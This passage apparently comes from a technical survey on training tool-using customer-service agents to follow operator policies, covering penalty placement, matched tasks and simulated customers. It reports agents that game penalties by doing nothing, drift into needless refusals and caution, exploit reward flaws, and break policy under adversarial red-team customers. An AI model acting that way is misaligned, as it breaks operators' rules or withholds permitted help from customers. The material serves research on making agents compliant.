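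The correction also assumes that errors are random among right answers and among wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment whose wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes. The second method failed there even when given the true error rates. A clause scored on the wrong reading is closer to that case than to random error, and the trainer can't estimate an error rate for it until someone decides which reading is right.

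## Placing the penalty on the action that broke the rule

Even when a checker correctly flags an attempt, the penalty can fall on the wrong behaviour. With r = u − λv, the trainer subtracts the penalty from a single score, and the resulting advantage applies to every message and tool call in the attempt. In the earlier group of four attempts at the basic economy task, the attempt that changed the flight had an advantage of −1.34. Training on it makes the forbidden change less likely, but it also discourages the booking lookup before it, which the agent should do every time. The attempt that upgraded without confirmation still had an advantage of +0.45 after the penalty, so training makes the unconfirmed upgrade more likely.

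Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve reward or blame. *TRACE* (2026) scores each tool call separately because a failed attempt at a long search can contain many useful steps, which would otherwise receive the same negative advantage as the mistake.

Some of this misplaced blame cancels out, because compliant attempts contain the same lookup and training on them makes it more likely. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) proves that when the agent's choice on a turn has no effect on the final reward, the updates for that turn average to zero over many attempts. In any one batch, however, those updates add noise. Scoring each turn separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns on which the choice does affect the reward. The benefit therefore doubles when that share falls from one turn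 in 4 to one in 16. The paper confirms this relationship in an artificial environment, but the relationship assumes perfect estimates of each turn's value, and the benefit shrinks as the estimates get worse.

Penalising the specific action that broke the rule seems well suited to policy violations, because most conversations contain only a few tool calls that could break one. A program that replays the tool calls also identifies the offending call, so the trainer doesn't have to estimate which turn broke the rule.

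### Trajectory, turn or token

A trainer can penalise a whole trajectory, one turn (a single message or tool call), or particular tokens within a turn. ToolRLA's 10-point deduction applies to the whole trajectory.

Developers already use the finer levels for technical errors. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying a penalty of −0.05 only to the tokens of a step whose tool call failed, while the final success score applies to every token in the trajectory.

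*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more elaborate scheme for malformed output and faulty tool calls. In an attempt with a positive advantage, flagged tokens get zero, and the trainer spreads the credit they would have received over the unflagged tokens. In an attempt with a negative advantage, flagged tokens get a larger penalty and the others a smaller one. Suppose an attempt has 100 tokens, 10 of them flagged. If its advantage is +1, the flagged tokens get 0 and the other 90 get +1.11 each. If its advantage is −1 and the trainer doubles the penalty on flagged tokens, they get −2 and the others get −0.89. The total is the same as before in both cases. (The real calculation balances the totals over a whole batch and limits the adjustments.)

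Applied to operator policy, this scheme would stop training from reinforcing an unconfirmed upgrade in a successful attempt, but it wouldn't directly discourage the upgrade. Discouraging it directly requires giving the flagged call a negative advantage, even when the attempt as a whole did well.

### RLVP's two channels

Li and Shi designed RLVP to penalise the specific action that broke a rule. The outcome reward still applies to the whole attempt, but a fixed program called the rule engine also examines each action together with the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens get a penalty of −λ. If the action is a step that a rule requires, such as asking for confirmation, its tokens get a credit of +β. The trainer normalises the outcome rewards and the rule-engine scores separately before combining them, so that the outcome rewards don't overwhelm the rarer rule scores.

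The table applies this to the basic economy task. It assumes that, after normalisation, the penalty is worth 1.5 and the credit 0.5.

| Attempt | Step | One score for the attempt | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms, then upgrades | Asks for a yes | +1.34 | +1.5 |
| Confirms, then upgrades | Upgrades the ticket | +1.34 | +1 |
| Upgrades without a yes | Looks up the booking | +0.45 | +1 |
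| Upgrades without a yes | Upgrades the ticket | +0.45 | −0.5 |
| Changes the flight | Looks up the booking | −1.34 | −1 |
| Changes the flight | Changes the flight | −1.34 | −2.5 |

Training now discourages the unconfirmed upgrade while reinforcing the lookup before it. But the lookup before the forbidden flight change still gets −1, because RLVP assigns only the rule scores to specific actions and applies the outcome reward to every action. The size of the penalty matters as much as before. If it were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the unconfirmed upgrade would get +0.5 and training would reinforce it.

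If the agent reasons in writing before it acts, the trainer also has to decide whether the penalty should cover that reasoning. Once the agent has written that it will upgrade the ticket, the tool call is almost certain to follow, so penalising only the call's tokens may do little to change the decision.

### Learning from groups with identical outcomes

Li and Shi explain with a formula why a second channel helps when every attempt in a group fails, or every one succeeds, and the outcome reward gives no signal. If O is the outcome reward, Φ is the total of the rule-engine scores and β is their weight, the reward is R = O + βΦ and its variance within the group is

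Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

For a penalty alone, in the notation used so far, this becomes

Var(r) = Var(u) + λ²Var(v) − 2λCov(u, v)

If u is the same for every attempt, the first and last terms are zero, which leaves λ²Var(v). The group therefore still provides a training signal as long as some attempts contain more violations than others. Such variation is likely on hard tasks early in training, because the agent breaks rules in some attempts and not in others. Late in training, the same term can separate successes that broke a rule from those that didn't.

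The covariance term can also make the penalty cancel the signal from the outcome reward. If two attempts succeed by breaking a rule and two are refusals, all four score 0 at λ = 1. Separate channels avoid this because the outcome reward still reinforces the useful steps of the successful attempts, while the penalty applies only to the forbidden call.

Li and Shi measured the effect on chains of file operations, with rules such as reading a file before overwriting it. With the outcome reward alone, 65% of training steps had a group in which every attempt failed with the same reward, so the agent learned nothing from them. The rule engine reduced the share of such steps to 8%.

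The variance formula applies equally to a penalty on the whole trajectory, so it supports having a penalty but doesn't justify placing it on particular tokens. The evidence for placement comes from another comparison on the same tasks. When Li and Shi added the rule scores into a single score for the attempt, the agent needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same success rate.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to fix software bugs that were too hard for it, and it solved essentially none with or without the rule engine. Training on the outcome reward alone left its behaviour unchanged, at about 1.5 productive actions per episode. With the rule engine, two runs ended at 6.5 and 11.4 productive actions, and the agent less often repeated failed commands or made untested edits. The credits directly rewarded some of the productive actions, so the fall in penalised behaviour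 is more informative than the rise in productive actions.

### Fewer violations, but few completed tasks

The main experiments used simulated system administration and customer service tasks. Rules required agents, for example, to check a precondition before acting and not to repeat a request that someone had just refused. Breaking these rules did not affect the outcome reward, and agents trained on that reward alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. RLVP reduced violations to near zero and kept success high in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they did not comply by doing less.

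Li and Shi then used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real shell commands inside a container and can cause damage there, such as deleting a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Tasks completed | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

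Violations fell by more than four fifths even though the agent did more. The difference in success rate is smaller than the variation between runs. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty would lower the success rate of an agent that can do the tasks. A capable agent could fail more tasks by avoiding risky commands, because a risky command might be the one that completes the task.

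The study as a whole has other limits. Li and Shi wrote the main rules by hand and did not test RLVP on the live phone calls that motivated it. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and deals with customer service for its users, so the company has a commercial interest in the method. Li and Shi state that a coding agent carried out the planning, experiments and writing under their direction and review. They also report unstable results. In an early theorem-proving run, a variant of the method appeared to learn 2.4 times faster, but when they repeated the run with identical settings, it was slower than the baseline.

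### Four design rules

Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments.

- Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
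- Make sure the agent sometimes performs the compliant action during training, and that it can't earn the credit or avoid the penalty by gaming the check.

The rule against training on a penalty alone has the clearest support. In a theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five different reward signals, three times each. One signal only penalised proof steps that caused an error, with no outcome reward or credit. Success fell to essentially zero in all three of its runs, because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing. The model kept working in every run that used one of the three signals without a penalty.

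The last of the five signals combined a penalty with a credit. Training with it collapsed in two runs and reached perfect success in the third, so adding a credit doesn't reliably fix a badly chosen penalty. On the rule-following tasks, agents consistently became both successful and compliant only when Li and Shi combined penalties, credits and a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, then phased out the rule scores once the agents complied.

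The scripted examples help because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent sometimes tries. In one task, writing to a protected file had no effect unless the agent first read an access file and requested permission. The untrained agent never read that file, even with the rule in its prompt, and every method that used only rewards ended with a 0% success rate. Adding one demonstration raised the success rate on new tasks to 100%. An agent that never asks for confirmation would have the same problem, because it would never receive credit for asking.

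When Li and Shi kept the rule scores on, the agent drifted towards long, overly cautious episodes. But phasing them out leaves an outcome-only reward, which doesn't encourage the agent to keep asking for confirmation, so the habit could fade if training continues.

Li and Shi tested whether a judge could replace the rule engine by comparing the two on customer-service tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter agent. The judge, which was the same model as the agent, caught every violation but had a false-positive rate of about 6%. Agents trained with the judge averaged 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, while those trained with the rule engine averaged 0.38 violations and had a success rate of 0.33. Li and Shi call the rule engine decisive in every run, but the success rate's standard deviation over the three runs was 0.47, which is what one fully successful run and two complete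 failures would give.

### The airline tasks

RLVP did less well on τ-bench's airline tasks. Li and Shi first tried general rules about the order of steps, like those that had worked for file operations. The agent soon stopped making the risky calls altogether, since that was the easiest way to avoid making one without confirmation. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem, as did a set that included the ban on modifying basic economy reservations. Neither set produced a higher average reward than training on outcomes alone. Over 20 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the set that included the ban.

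This is consistent with the earlier finding that the final database check already enforces much of the airline's policy, including the basic economy ban. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and rules about forbidden actions can't settle that. But these figures measure task reward, so they don't show whether the penalties reduced violations that the database check misses.

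### How rewarding each turn can backfire

Even if scoring individual actions helps with violations, scoring every turn can lower an agent's pass rate. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) scored every turn on the airline tasks. They gave 1 point for a tool call that matched the answer key, 0.3 for any lookup and 0.1 for any other write call, and deducted small amounts for errors and repeated calls. Their 30-billion-parameter agent then passed 54% of a separate set of airline tasks, compared with 58% before this training and 68% after training with an outcome reward alone.

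They attribute part of the loss to a conflict between two advantages. A lookup's own reward gave it an advantage of about +0.05, but in failed attempts the outcome advantage was about −0.87. The sum was negative, so training discouraged the lookups that the extra reward was meant to encourage. Lookups were also equally common in successful and failed attempts, so they didn't help distinguish the two.

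Modecrua and colleagues' remedy is Iterative Reward Calibration. The trainer collects attempts, measures how strongly each kind of action is associated with success, and sets its reward to match. In this case, the reward for lookups fell from 0.3 to 0, and the reward for write calls that didn't match the answer key fell from +0.1 to −0.1. The trainer then computes the final advantages and checks whether they have the intended sign for each kind of action. To keep the outcome from overwhelming everything else, Modecrua and colleagues also reduced its weight for early turns and multiplied the separate outcome advantage by 0.3.

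| | 4-billion-parameter agent | 30-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Uncalibrated turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

Calibration added 2.1 and 1.5 points compared with the outcome reward alone. With 50 tasks and four attempts at each, 1.5 points is three conversations. The smaller agent's 66.7% is the top of a range from 59.1% to 66.7% that the paper gives for one version of the training. Another version, which used the calibrated rewards with the same learning rate and number of steps as the outcome-only run, reached 62.0%, below that run's 64.6%.

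The 14-point loss is weak evidence against turn-level rewards too. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of it to a lower learning rate, 25% to training effort spent on uninformative turns, and only 5% (0.7 points) to the conflicting advantages, the mechanism they emphasise most.

Their check on the sign of the final advantage is still useful for penalties, where the conflict can be in the opposite direction. A forbidden call in a successful attempt has a positive outcome advantage and a negative penalty, so training discourages the call only if the penalty outweighs the outcome advantage. A trainer can compute the average final advantage of flagged calls before the first update and check whether it is negative.

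### Should the outcome reward be concentrated too?

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether placing the outcome reward more precisely helps, using τ²-bench's shop tasks and a 14-billion-parameter agent. Every version learned from the same attempts, each scored by how much of the database ended up correct. One version spread the resulting advantage over all turns, and another concentrated it on the turns that had brought the database closer to the correct state.

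The agent completed 36.7% of new tasks before training, 40.3% after training with evenly spread credit, and 34.0% after training with credit concentrated on the productive turns. On a measure of partial progress, concentrating credit on randomly chosen turns did about as badly as concentrating it on the productive ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm came from leaving most turns without credit. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came from one turn, the final write to the database. The agent needed five to eight tool calls to succeed, but the lookups among them got no credit because they don't change the database.

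In a later test with a different model and benchmark, spreading the same total credit over more turns reduced the loss from concentrating it, and the loss disappeared once every tool call received some credit. All these comparisons cover only the first update to the model, so they don't show how the methods would differ after long training.

These results are not evidence against penalising a single forbidden call, because Zhou and colleagues moved credit for success, which depends on a whole chain of actions. A violation often depends on one call, which the checker identifies. Their findings support RLVP's choice to leave the outcome reward spread over the whole attempt and add the penalty separately.

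### A judge for every turn

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) use a language model instead of a program to identify the faulty turn. They developed this method, Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL), partly because training on outcomes had made their shop agent overconfident. The agent cancelled orders without asking customers to confirm.

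The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the whole conversation along with the correct tool calls and scores each turn 1 for correct, 0 for a minor problem or −1 for a major error. It can give −1 to only one turn per conversation, so that later errors caused by that mistake don't also count as major. Completing the task adds 10 points, a major error subtracts 5, and the positive turn scores together add at most 5. A perfect attempt therefore scores 15, and a failed attempt with a major error scores between −5 and 0.

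Training an 8-billion-parameter agent on outcomes alone raised its success rate on the shop tasks from 42.6% to 51.3%. Adding the judge raised it to 53.9%, a gain of 2.6 points, or three more of the 115 tasks. Also mixing maths problems into the training, to encourage the agent to keep reconsidering its reasoning, raised it to 57.4%. The often-quoted gain of about 6 points over outcome-only training therefore comes from the judge and the maths problems together.

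In the version of TARL that produced these results, the trainer adds the turn scores to the outcome score and applies the total to the whole trajectory, although *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists TARL among turn-level methods. Tan and colleagues also tried applying each score to its own turn, using PPO, a training algorithm that can assign different advantages to different tokens. Training became unstable, and the reward fell below that of PPO without the judge. They suspect that placing scores this precisely relies too heavily on the judge correctly identifying the turn at fault.

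That explanation is plausible, and it helps reconcile their result with RLVP's. A program can identify with certainty which call broke a basic economy rule, provided the rule is correct. A judge may recognise that something went wrong but blame the wrong turn. If so, penalising the whole trajectory is safer, because the penalty still covers the faulty turn.

### Violations by omission

Li and Shi's first design rule includes "penalize commission, never omission". Taken literally, this would exclude much of an operator policy from the penalty, since most of the shop's and the airline's requirements are procedures an agent can omit.

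Most of these omissions come before an action that the trainer can penalise. If an agent upgrades a ticket without asking, the penalty goes on the upgrade call, because the rule forbids making that call before asking. The agent may then learn to avoid upgrades instead of learning to ask first. The credit for asking helps prevent this, but the outcome reward must also make permitted upgrades worth completing.

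Developers can also penalise actions with unmet preconditions without writing a rule for each precondition. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a penalty for any action that returns a result the agent has already seen in the same episode. If every action with an unmet precondition returns the same error message, the penalty applies to every such action after the first. But the airline's software carries out forbidden calls without returning an error. A gate could return one, but the message would have to be the same each time for the penalty to apply. A message that explains which rule applied is more helpful to the agent.

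Some duties, such as the phone company's requirement to confirm that a repair worked, arise only after an action, so there is no forbidden call to penalise. A trainer can instead treat ending the conversation without fulfilling the duty as the violation, and penalise the agent's last message. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses a similar penalty for agents that exchange information: an agent that leaves a request unanswered when it could have answered it loses 0.10 on that response. This works because a program can check that the request was pending and which agent should have answered it.

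When a message omits a required detail, the penalty should fall on that message. For example, an agent might ask a customer to confirm an upgrade without mentioning the price. Penalising the upgrade call would punish a step the customer had agreed to, while penalising every question would discourage the agent from asking. The credit for asking should apply only to questions that list the required details.

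For other violations, any choice of a single action is arbitrary. In the earlier example of three 90-dollar purchases that together exceed a daily limit, a penalty based on a running total would fall on the third, but the first may have been the least urgent and the one the agent should have skipped. An agent may also misread a booking date early on and make a forbidden cancellation several turns later. Penalising the cancellation discourages the harmful call without correcting the misreading. The trainer can instead spread the penalty over all the actions that contributed, or apply it to the whole trajectory and accept that this also penalises some harmless steps. A trainer who uses violating trajectories as negative examples must similarly choose whether to cut them off at the forbidden call.

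## Training tasks in which the rules matter

However precisely a trainer places a penalty, it has an effect only on tasks where some attempts break the rule and others do not, because subtracting the group mean removes any penalty that all attempts share. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in a share p of its attempts at a task. The chance that a group of n attempts contains both violating and compliant ones is

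1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has probability p of breaking a rule, the chance that eight attempts include both some that break it and some that don't is 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 5%, and 8% when p is 1%. Most tasks give the agent no occasion to break any given rule, and for those tasks the chance is zero. For example, a customer's request to add a bag gives the agent no reason to change a basic economy flight.

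The training environment must put the agent in situations where it is likely to make mistakes. It needs requests that the agent must refuse, nearly identical ones that it must grant, customers who press for things they cannot have, and tools that carry out forbidden calls instead of blocking them.

### One clause, two tasks

The ban on changing basic economy flights yields a matched pair of tasks. In both, the customer follows an identical script, asking to move to a later flight and turning down any upgrade, which avoids the disputed route of upgrading and then changing the flight. The tasks differ in only one booking field. In the first task, the field is "basic economy" and the correct final database has the original flight. In the second, it is "economy" and the correct final database has the later flight.

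The table gives the reward for three habits, with a penalty weight of 0.5, when the agent always gets the customer's confirmation before a write call.

| Habit | Basic economy ticket | Economy ticket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every flight | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Refuses every change | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Looks up the cabin and applies the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The customer says the same thing in both tasks, so the agent can tell them apart only by looking up the booking. Training on the pair therefore rewards the lookup as well as the right decision.

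Other clauses give pairs of tasks in the same way. For the 24-hour cancellation rule, one booking could be 23 hours old and the other 25, with both customers claiming to have booked within the last day. For the confirmation rule, the pair differs in the customer's response instead of the booking. One customer agrees to the upgrade on hearing the price, and the other says no. A missing confirmation usually leaves no trace in the database, but with this pair, an agent that upgrades without asking fails the second task. *EDGEGEN* (2026) describes a way to automate some of this work by generating "compliance-aware databases" and building edge-case tasks from them.

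The proportion of forbidden requests also matters. According to Kang and colleagues, only 7 of the shop's 114 tasks require the agent to withhold a forbidden change, while the other 107 require it to make a permitted one. The phone company's tasks are more evenly split, with 43 of the first kind and 71 of the second. Under the scoring in the table, a shop agent that granted every request and made no other mistakes would average 0.91.

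*Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training agents for long-running work, analyses this problem in a small model with two contexts and two actions, each of which is right in one context. The log-odds of choosing the first action are

(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

Here z describes the context, w is how strongly the agent responds to it, and b is a preference for an action whatever the context. In the running example, z would be the cabin, and the actions would be changing the flight and refusing. If one action is right too often in training, the agent can raise its reward by increasing that action's b and ignoring z. The paper proves that, with a basic form of reinforcement learning, the agent learns to follow the context if the tasks are balanced enough, while an imbalance produces a fixed preference that generalises poorly. The model is too simple to show what proportion of a real agent's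 training requests should be forbidden ones.

The training tools must also allow actions that the policy forbids. If the airline's software rejected forbidden flight changes, the database would end up the same whether the agent attempted one or refused, and the outcome reward could not distinguish the two. The agent might then learn to attempt everything and rely on the software to block what is forbidden. In training, a wrongful cancellation affects only a simulated customer, and the company can still block forbidden actions when it deploys the agent.

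### Finding requests that the agent must refuse

Automatic task generators tend to produce requests that the agent should carry out. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds shop and airline tasks by sampling goals from the database, such as cancelling a particular order, and replacing exact order numbers with vaguer descriptions. A program then checks whether the agent's tool calls achieved every goal and lowers the score for unnecessary calls. This makes the tasks solvable and the checking exact, and the resulting 4-billion-parameter model did about as well as some much larger ones. But every goal is an action to carry out, so an agent that correctly refuses one cannot get full marks.

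The prompt for the simulated customer makes this worse by telling the customer to pursue its requests "even if the agent claims some requests are against policy". If every insistent customer in training is entitled to what they want, the agent may well learn to give in whenever a customer insists.

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, looked for forbidden requests in existing tasks. They ran an agent with instructions to satisfy the customer whatever the policy said, then checked whether any of its actions that weren't in the answer key broke a rule. This identified forbidden requests in 20 of the 50 original airline tasks. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before sensitive actions, and a tool for doing so, which produced another 30 cases. They collected these tasks for testing, but a trainer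 could find training tasks in the same way. Running the agent also confirms that the tools don't block the forbidden call.

### Turning failed attempts into new tasks

A trainer can also choose new tasks based on the agent's failures. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the τ²-bench shop. After every 12 batches of attempts, a language model reads a sample of failures, along with the correct actions and the deductions, and lists the recurring errors. It also reads some successes, to avoid requesting more tasks of a kind the agent has mastered. Another model then writes up to 10 new tasks aimed at those errors. For example, if the agent keeps picking the wrong product variant, customers in the new tasks ask about items with similar names. To ensure that each task has a solution, this second model starts with a sequence of tool calls that works in the shop's software, then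 writes the customer's request.

The agent earns 1 point for a successful attempt and loses 0.5 if it changes anything before authenticating the customer. It loses smaller amounts for malformed tool calls, repeated identical calls and excessive length. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The general tasks were a fixed set generated before training.

| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | General tasks | SENTINEL |
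|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 66.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on 2,872 example conversations | 74.3 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

Training on targeted tasks helped both models, but training on general tasks lowered the fine-tuned model's success by 6.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model may have started repeating tool calls or exploiting flaws in the reward. Fine-tuning on examples alone reached 74.3%, almost as high as SENTINEL reached when it started from the original model.

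The results are good evidence for choosing tasks based on failure, but they provide little evidence about the authentication penalty. Every run in the main results includes the penalty, and the results measure success rather than violations.

The penalty may also have been too small to make some violations count as failures. SENTINEL counts an attempt as a failure if its reward is below 0.5. An attempt that skips authentication but loses no other points scores exactly 0.5, so the loop treats it as evidence that the agent has mastered a skill. A slightly larger penalty would avoid this.

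SENTINEL discards groups in which every reward is 0 or every reward is 1. If the filter uses the full reward, it keeps a group in which all eight attempts succeed but two skip authentication. A filter based on success alone would discard that group, although the agent could learn the rule from it.

The loop seems better suited to finding permitted tasks than forbidden ones, since it builds each task from tool calls that complete the customer's goal. But its list of possible errors includes both policy violations and excessive caution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can miss rare situations because it works only from past failures.

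### A simulated customer inside the training loop

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as the first to include a simulated customer in reinforcement learning for tool use. GPT-4o plays the customer in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, and the agent attempts each task eight times. The customer responds to what the agent writes, so each attempt can take a different course. The training update covers only the agent's own messages and tool calls, so that the agent does not learn to produce the customer's messages or the tools' results.

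The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, with no penalties. Zhao and colleagues dropped the benchmark's requirement to tell the customer certain facts because they found that it interfered with learning which tools to call. On τ²-bench, their 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 50.2% to 67.3% for the shop and from 23.5% to 45.4% for the airline, partly because it had trained on tasks from the same two companies. For the phone company, which was not in its training tasks, the rate rose from 24.8% to 28.3%.

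As training went on, more groups consisted entirely of successes. The agent could have learned more from these groups only with a penalty for policy violations. It also transferred fewer customers to a human. Zhao and colleagues read this as greater efficiency, though the figures don't show whether the remaining transfers were the ones the policy requires.

### When the simulated customer is at fault

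A mistake by the customer model can give a compliant agent a failing score. Suppose the customer's script says to turn down any upgrade, but the customer model accepts one. The agent states the price, gets a yes and upgrades the ticket. It has followed the policy, but the final database is wrong, so u is 0. If the other attempts succeed, training makes the agent less likely to confirm the price with the customer as it did here.

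A checker that reads the conversation would find a valid yes and set v to 0, so the policy penalty is less exposed to this kind of mistake than the outcome reward. When the simulated customer and the agent both err, their mistakes can be hard to separate. Mishra and colleagues print a failed shop conversation in which the customer departs from its instructions in its first message and the agent later breaks the shop's policy.

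Other mistakes by the simulated customer help the agent. If the customer agrees to an action unprompted, before hearing the details, the agent can succeed without learning to ask for consent. *ARGUS* (2026) reports false-positive rates of up to 64.7% for final-state checks, where a false positive is a conversation that passed even though the simulated customer had strayed from its goal or revealed information improperly.

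The share of failures caused by the customer depends heavily on the simulator. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorts failures on τ²-bench by their main cause. Real people caused 21% of the failures in their conversations, and GPT 5.4 Mini caused 29% when it played the customer without any special method. The share was 94% when the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B played the customer using one user-simulation method. The agent succeeded in 7% of those conversations, or 53% after excluding failures caused by the customer or the environment. Training with that simulator would mostly penalise the agent for the customer's errors.

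Even a reliable simulator can spoil a noticeable share of conversations. Reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, judged 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) wrong. If errors were independent, a conversation with ten customer replies would have a 12% chance of containing at least one. This is close to the share of airline conversations that Barres and colleagues' annotators found spoiled, although not every wrong reply spoils a conversation.

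Wang and colleagues try to limit the problem by having a large model generate several candidate replies and choosing the best. A trainer could also compare each conversation with the customer's script and drop the attempts where the customer departed from it.

### Customers who push or mislead

Simulated customers can be too easy to deal with even when they follow their scripts faithfully. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when each of three frontier models played the customer. Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator on human conversations and on 13 awkward behaviours, such as hiding what the customer really wants or changing the request midway. In some of the simulator's training scenarios, the customer asks for something that conflicts with the company's stated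 policy. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer when tested on each of nine simulators that had not been used in training either group.

Nakash and colleagues simulated customers who know the policy and plan how to get around it. With nearly every combination of models they tried, agents broke the policy more often than with an ordinary customer who asks for something forbidden. On the airline tasks, the average violation rate rose by a little under a third. Agents also broke the shop's simple authentication rule more often. Reminding the agent of the relevant parts of the policy before each reply helped, but much of the benefit disappeared when the customer could try several times. The agents used models released in 2024, so current rates may differ. Nakash and colleagues did not train an agent against these customers.

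Their results still matter for training. An agent that resists ordinary customers will produce few violations, so the penalty will rarely apply. A more determined customer raises p and gives the agent more to learn from. But some determined customers should be entitled to what they ask for, or the agent may learn to refuse anyone who argues.

Training with customers who are harder to deal with doesn't always improve an agent. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random sentences in the simulated customer's replies. When 40% of sentences were hidden in testing, a 4-billion-parameter shop agent trained on complete replies succeeded in 41.2% of conversations, while one trained with 40% hidden succeeded in 39.2%. When tested on complete replies, the first agent succeeded in 53.9% and the second in 47.1%.

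One likely reason is that masking removes facts the agent needs, so a well-handled attempt can fail by bad luck. An insistent customer leaves those facts available. Phan and colleagues say the customers in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) are also difficult but still supply everything the task requires. Better credit assignment may also help. When Bao and colleagues compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation, training with incomplete replies became more useful, mainly on a separate set of booking tasks.

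### Changing the policy between tasks

If the policy never changes during training, the agent can learn its rules as habits and stop reading the text. An airline's agent, for example, might keep refusing to change basic economy tickets after the airline has decided to allow it.

To prevent this, a trainer can vary the policy. The booking and the request stay the same, but one version of the policy bans changes to basic economy flights and another permits them for a fee. The agent can then find the right answer only by reading the policy. Numbers, such as the 24-hour cancellation period or the five-passenger limit, are even easier to vary. The answer key and the checker must match each version, which is simple if the rule's code takes the number as an input but laborious if a person has to rewrite the rule.

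*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) instead trains the policy into the model, so that the prompt no longer has to contain it. On a simplified version of τ-bench, this shortened the input by 34.8% and slightly improved performance. The method suits a company whose rules rarely change, since each revision would require more training.

No published experiment appears to have varied an operator policy during reinforcement learning and then tested the agent on an unfamiliar one. SENTINEL used the same policy for training and testing. Zhao and colleagues came closer by first fine-tuning their agents on about 2,000 example conversations from nine settings, five of them invented, with policies drafted by language models and edited by people. This fine-tuning lowered the 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate on the phone-company tasks from 24.8% to 19.3%,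 and reinforcement learning on the shop and airline tasks then raised it to 28.3%. Nine settings may be too few, and task success is only an indirect measure of whether the agent read the phone company's rules.

General research on reinforcement learning gives some support for the idea. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes agents that can see what differs between their tasks from agents that cannot. When the difference is hidden, tasks with opposite right answers interfere with each other in training. An agent that can see the difference can tell the tasks apart, but how well it uses the information depends on the algorithm and its settings. An operator's agent has the policy in its prompt, so it can see the difference. The versions would still need to be balanced, because if nine in ten banned basic economy changes, an agent that refused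 without reading the policy would be right nine times in ten.

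## Using violations as negative examples

A trainer can also use a checker's verdicts to sort the agent's recorded attempts into ones to imitate and ones to avoid, instead of subtracting λ for each violation. Rejection sampling trains the agent only on the good attempts. Preference training pairs a good attempt with a bad one at the same task and trains the agent to favour the good one.

The trainer doesn't have to choose λ with either method, because all that matters is whether an attempt contains a violation. In the earlier group of four attempts at the basic economy task, only the attempt that refused the flight change, asked for confirmation and then upgraded the ticket was successful and compliant. Rejection sampling would train only on that attempt. Preference training could pair it with the unconfirmed upgrade or with the forbidden flight change. Neither method reinforces the unconfirmed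 upgrade, which still had an advantage of +0.45 when λ was 0.5.

However, sorting treats trivial violations the same as serious ones. In Sharma and colleagues' audit, 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 perfect runs broke at least one procedural rule, so a filter that applied every rule would have kept only ten.

### Training on clean successes

In rejection sampling, the agent attempts each task several times, a program keeps the attempts with u = 1 and v = 0, and the trainer fine-tunes the agent to make the messages and tool calls in those attempts more likely. This resembles the success-without-violation reward described earlier, but the discarded attempts have no effect on the agent, whereas online training with group-relative advantages would also make them less likely.

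The kept attempts come mostly from tasks the agent already does well. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used rejection sampling on 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard, and only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from the hard ones. Limiting the number of answers kept per task can help. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to check code, keeping at most five correct answers per group raised the score from 51.2 to 67.2.

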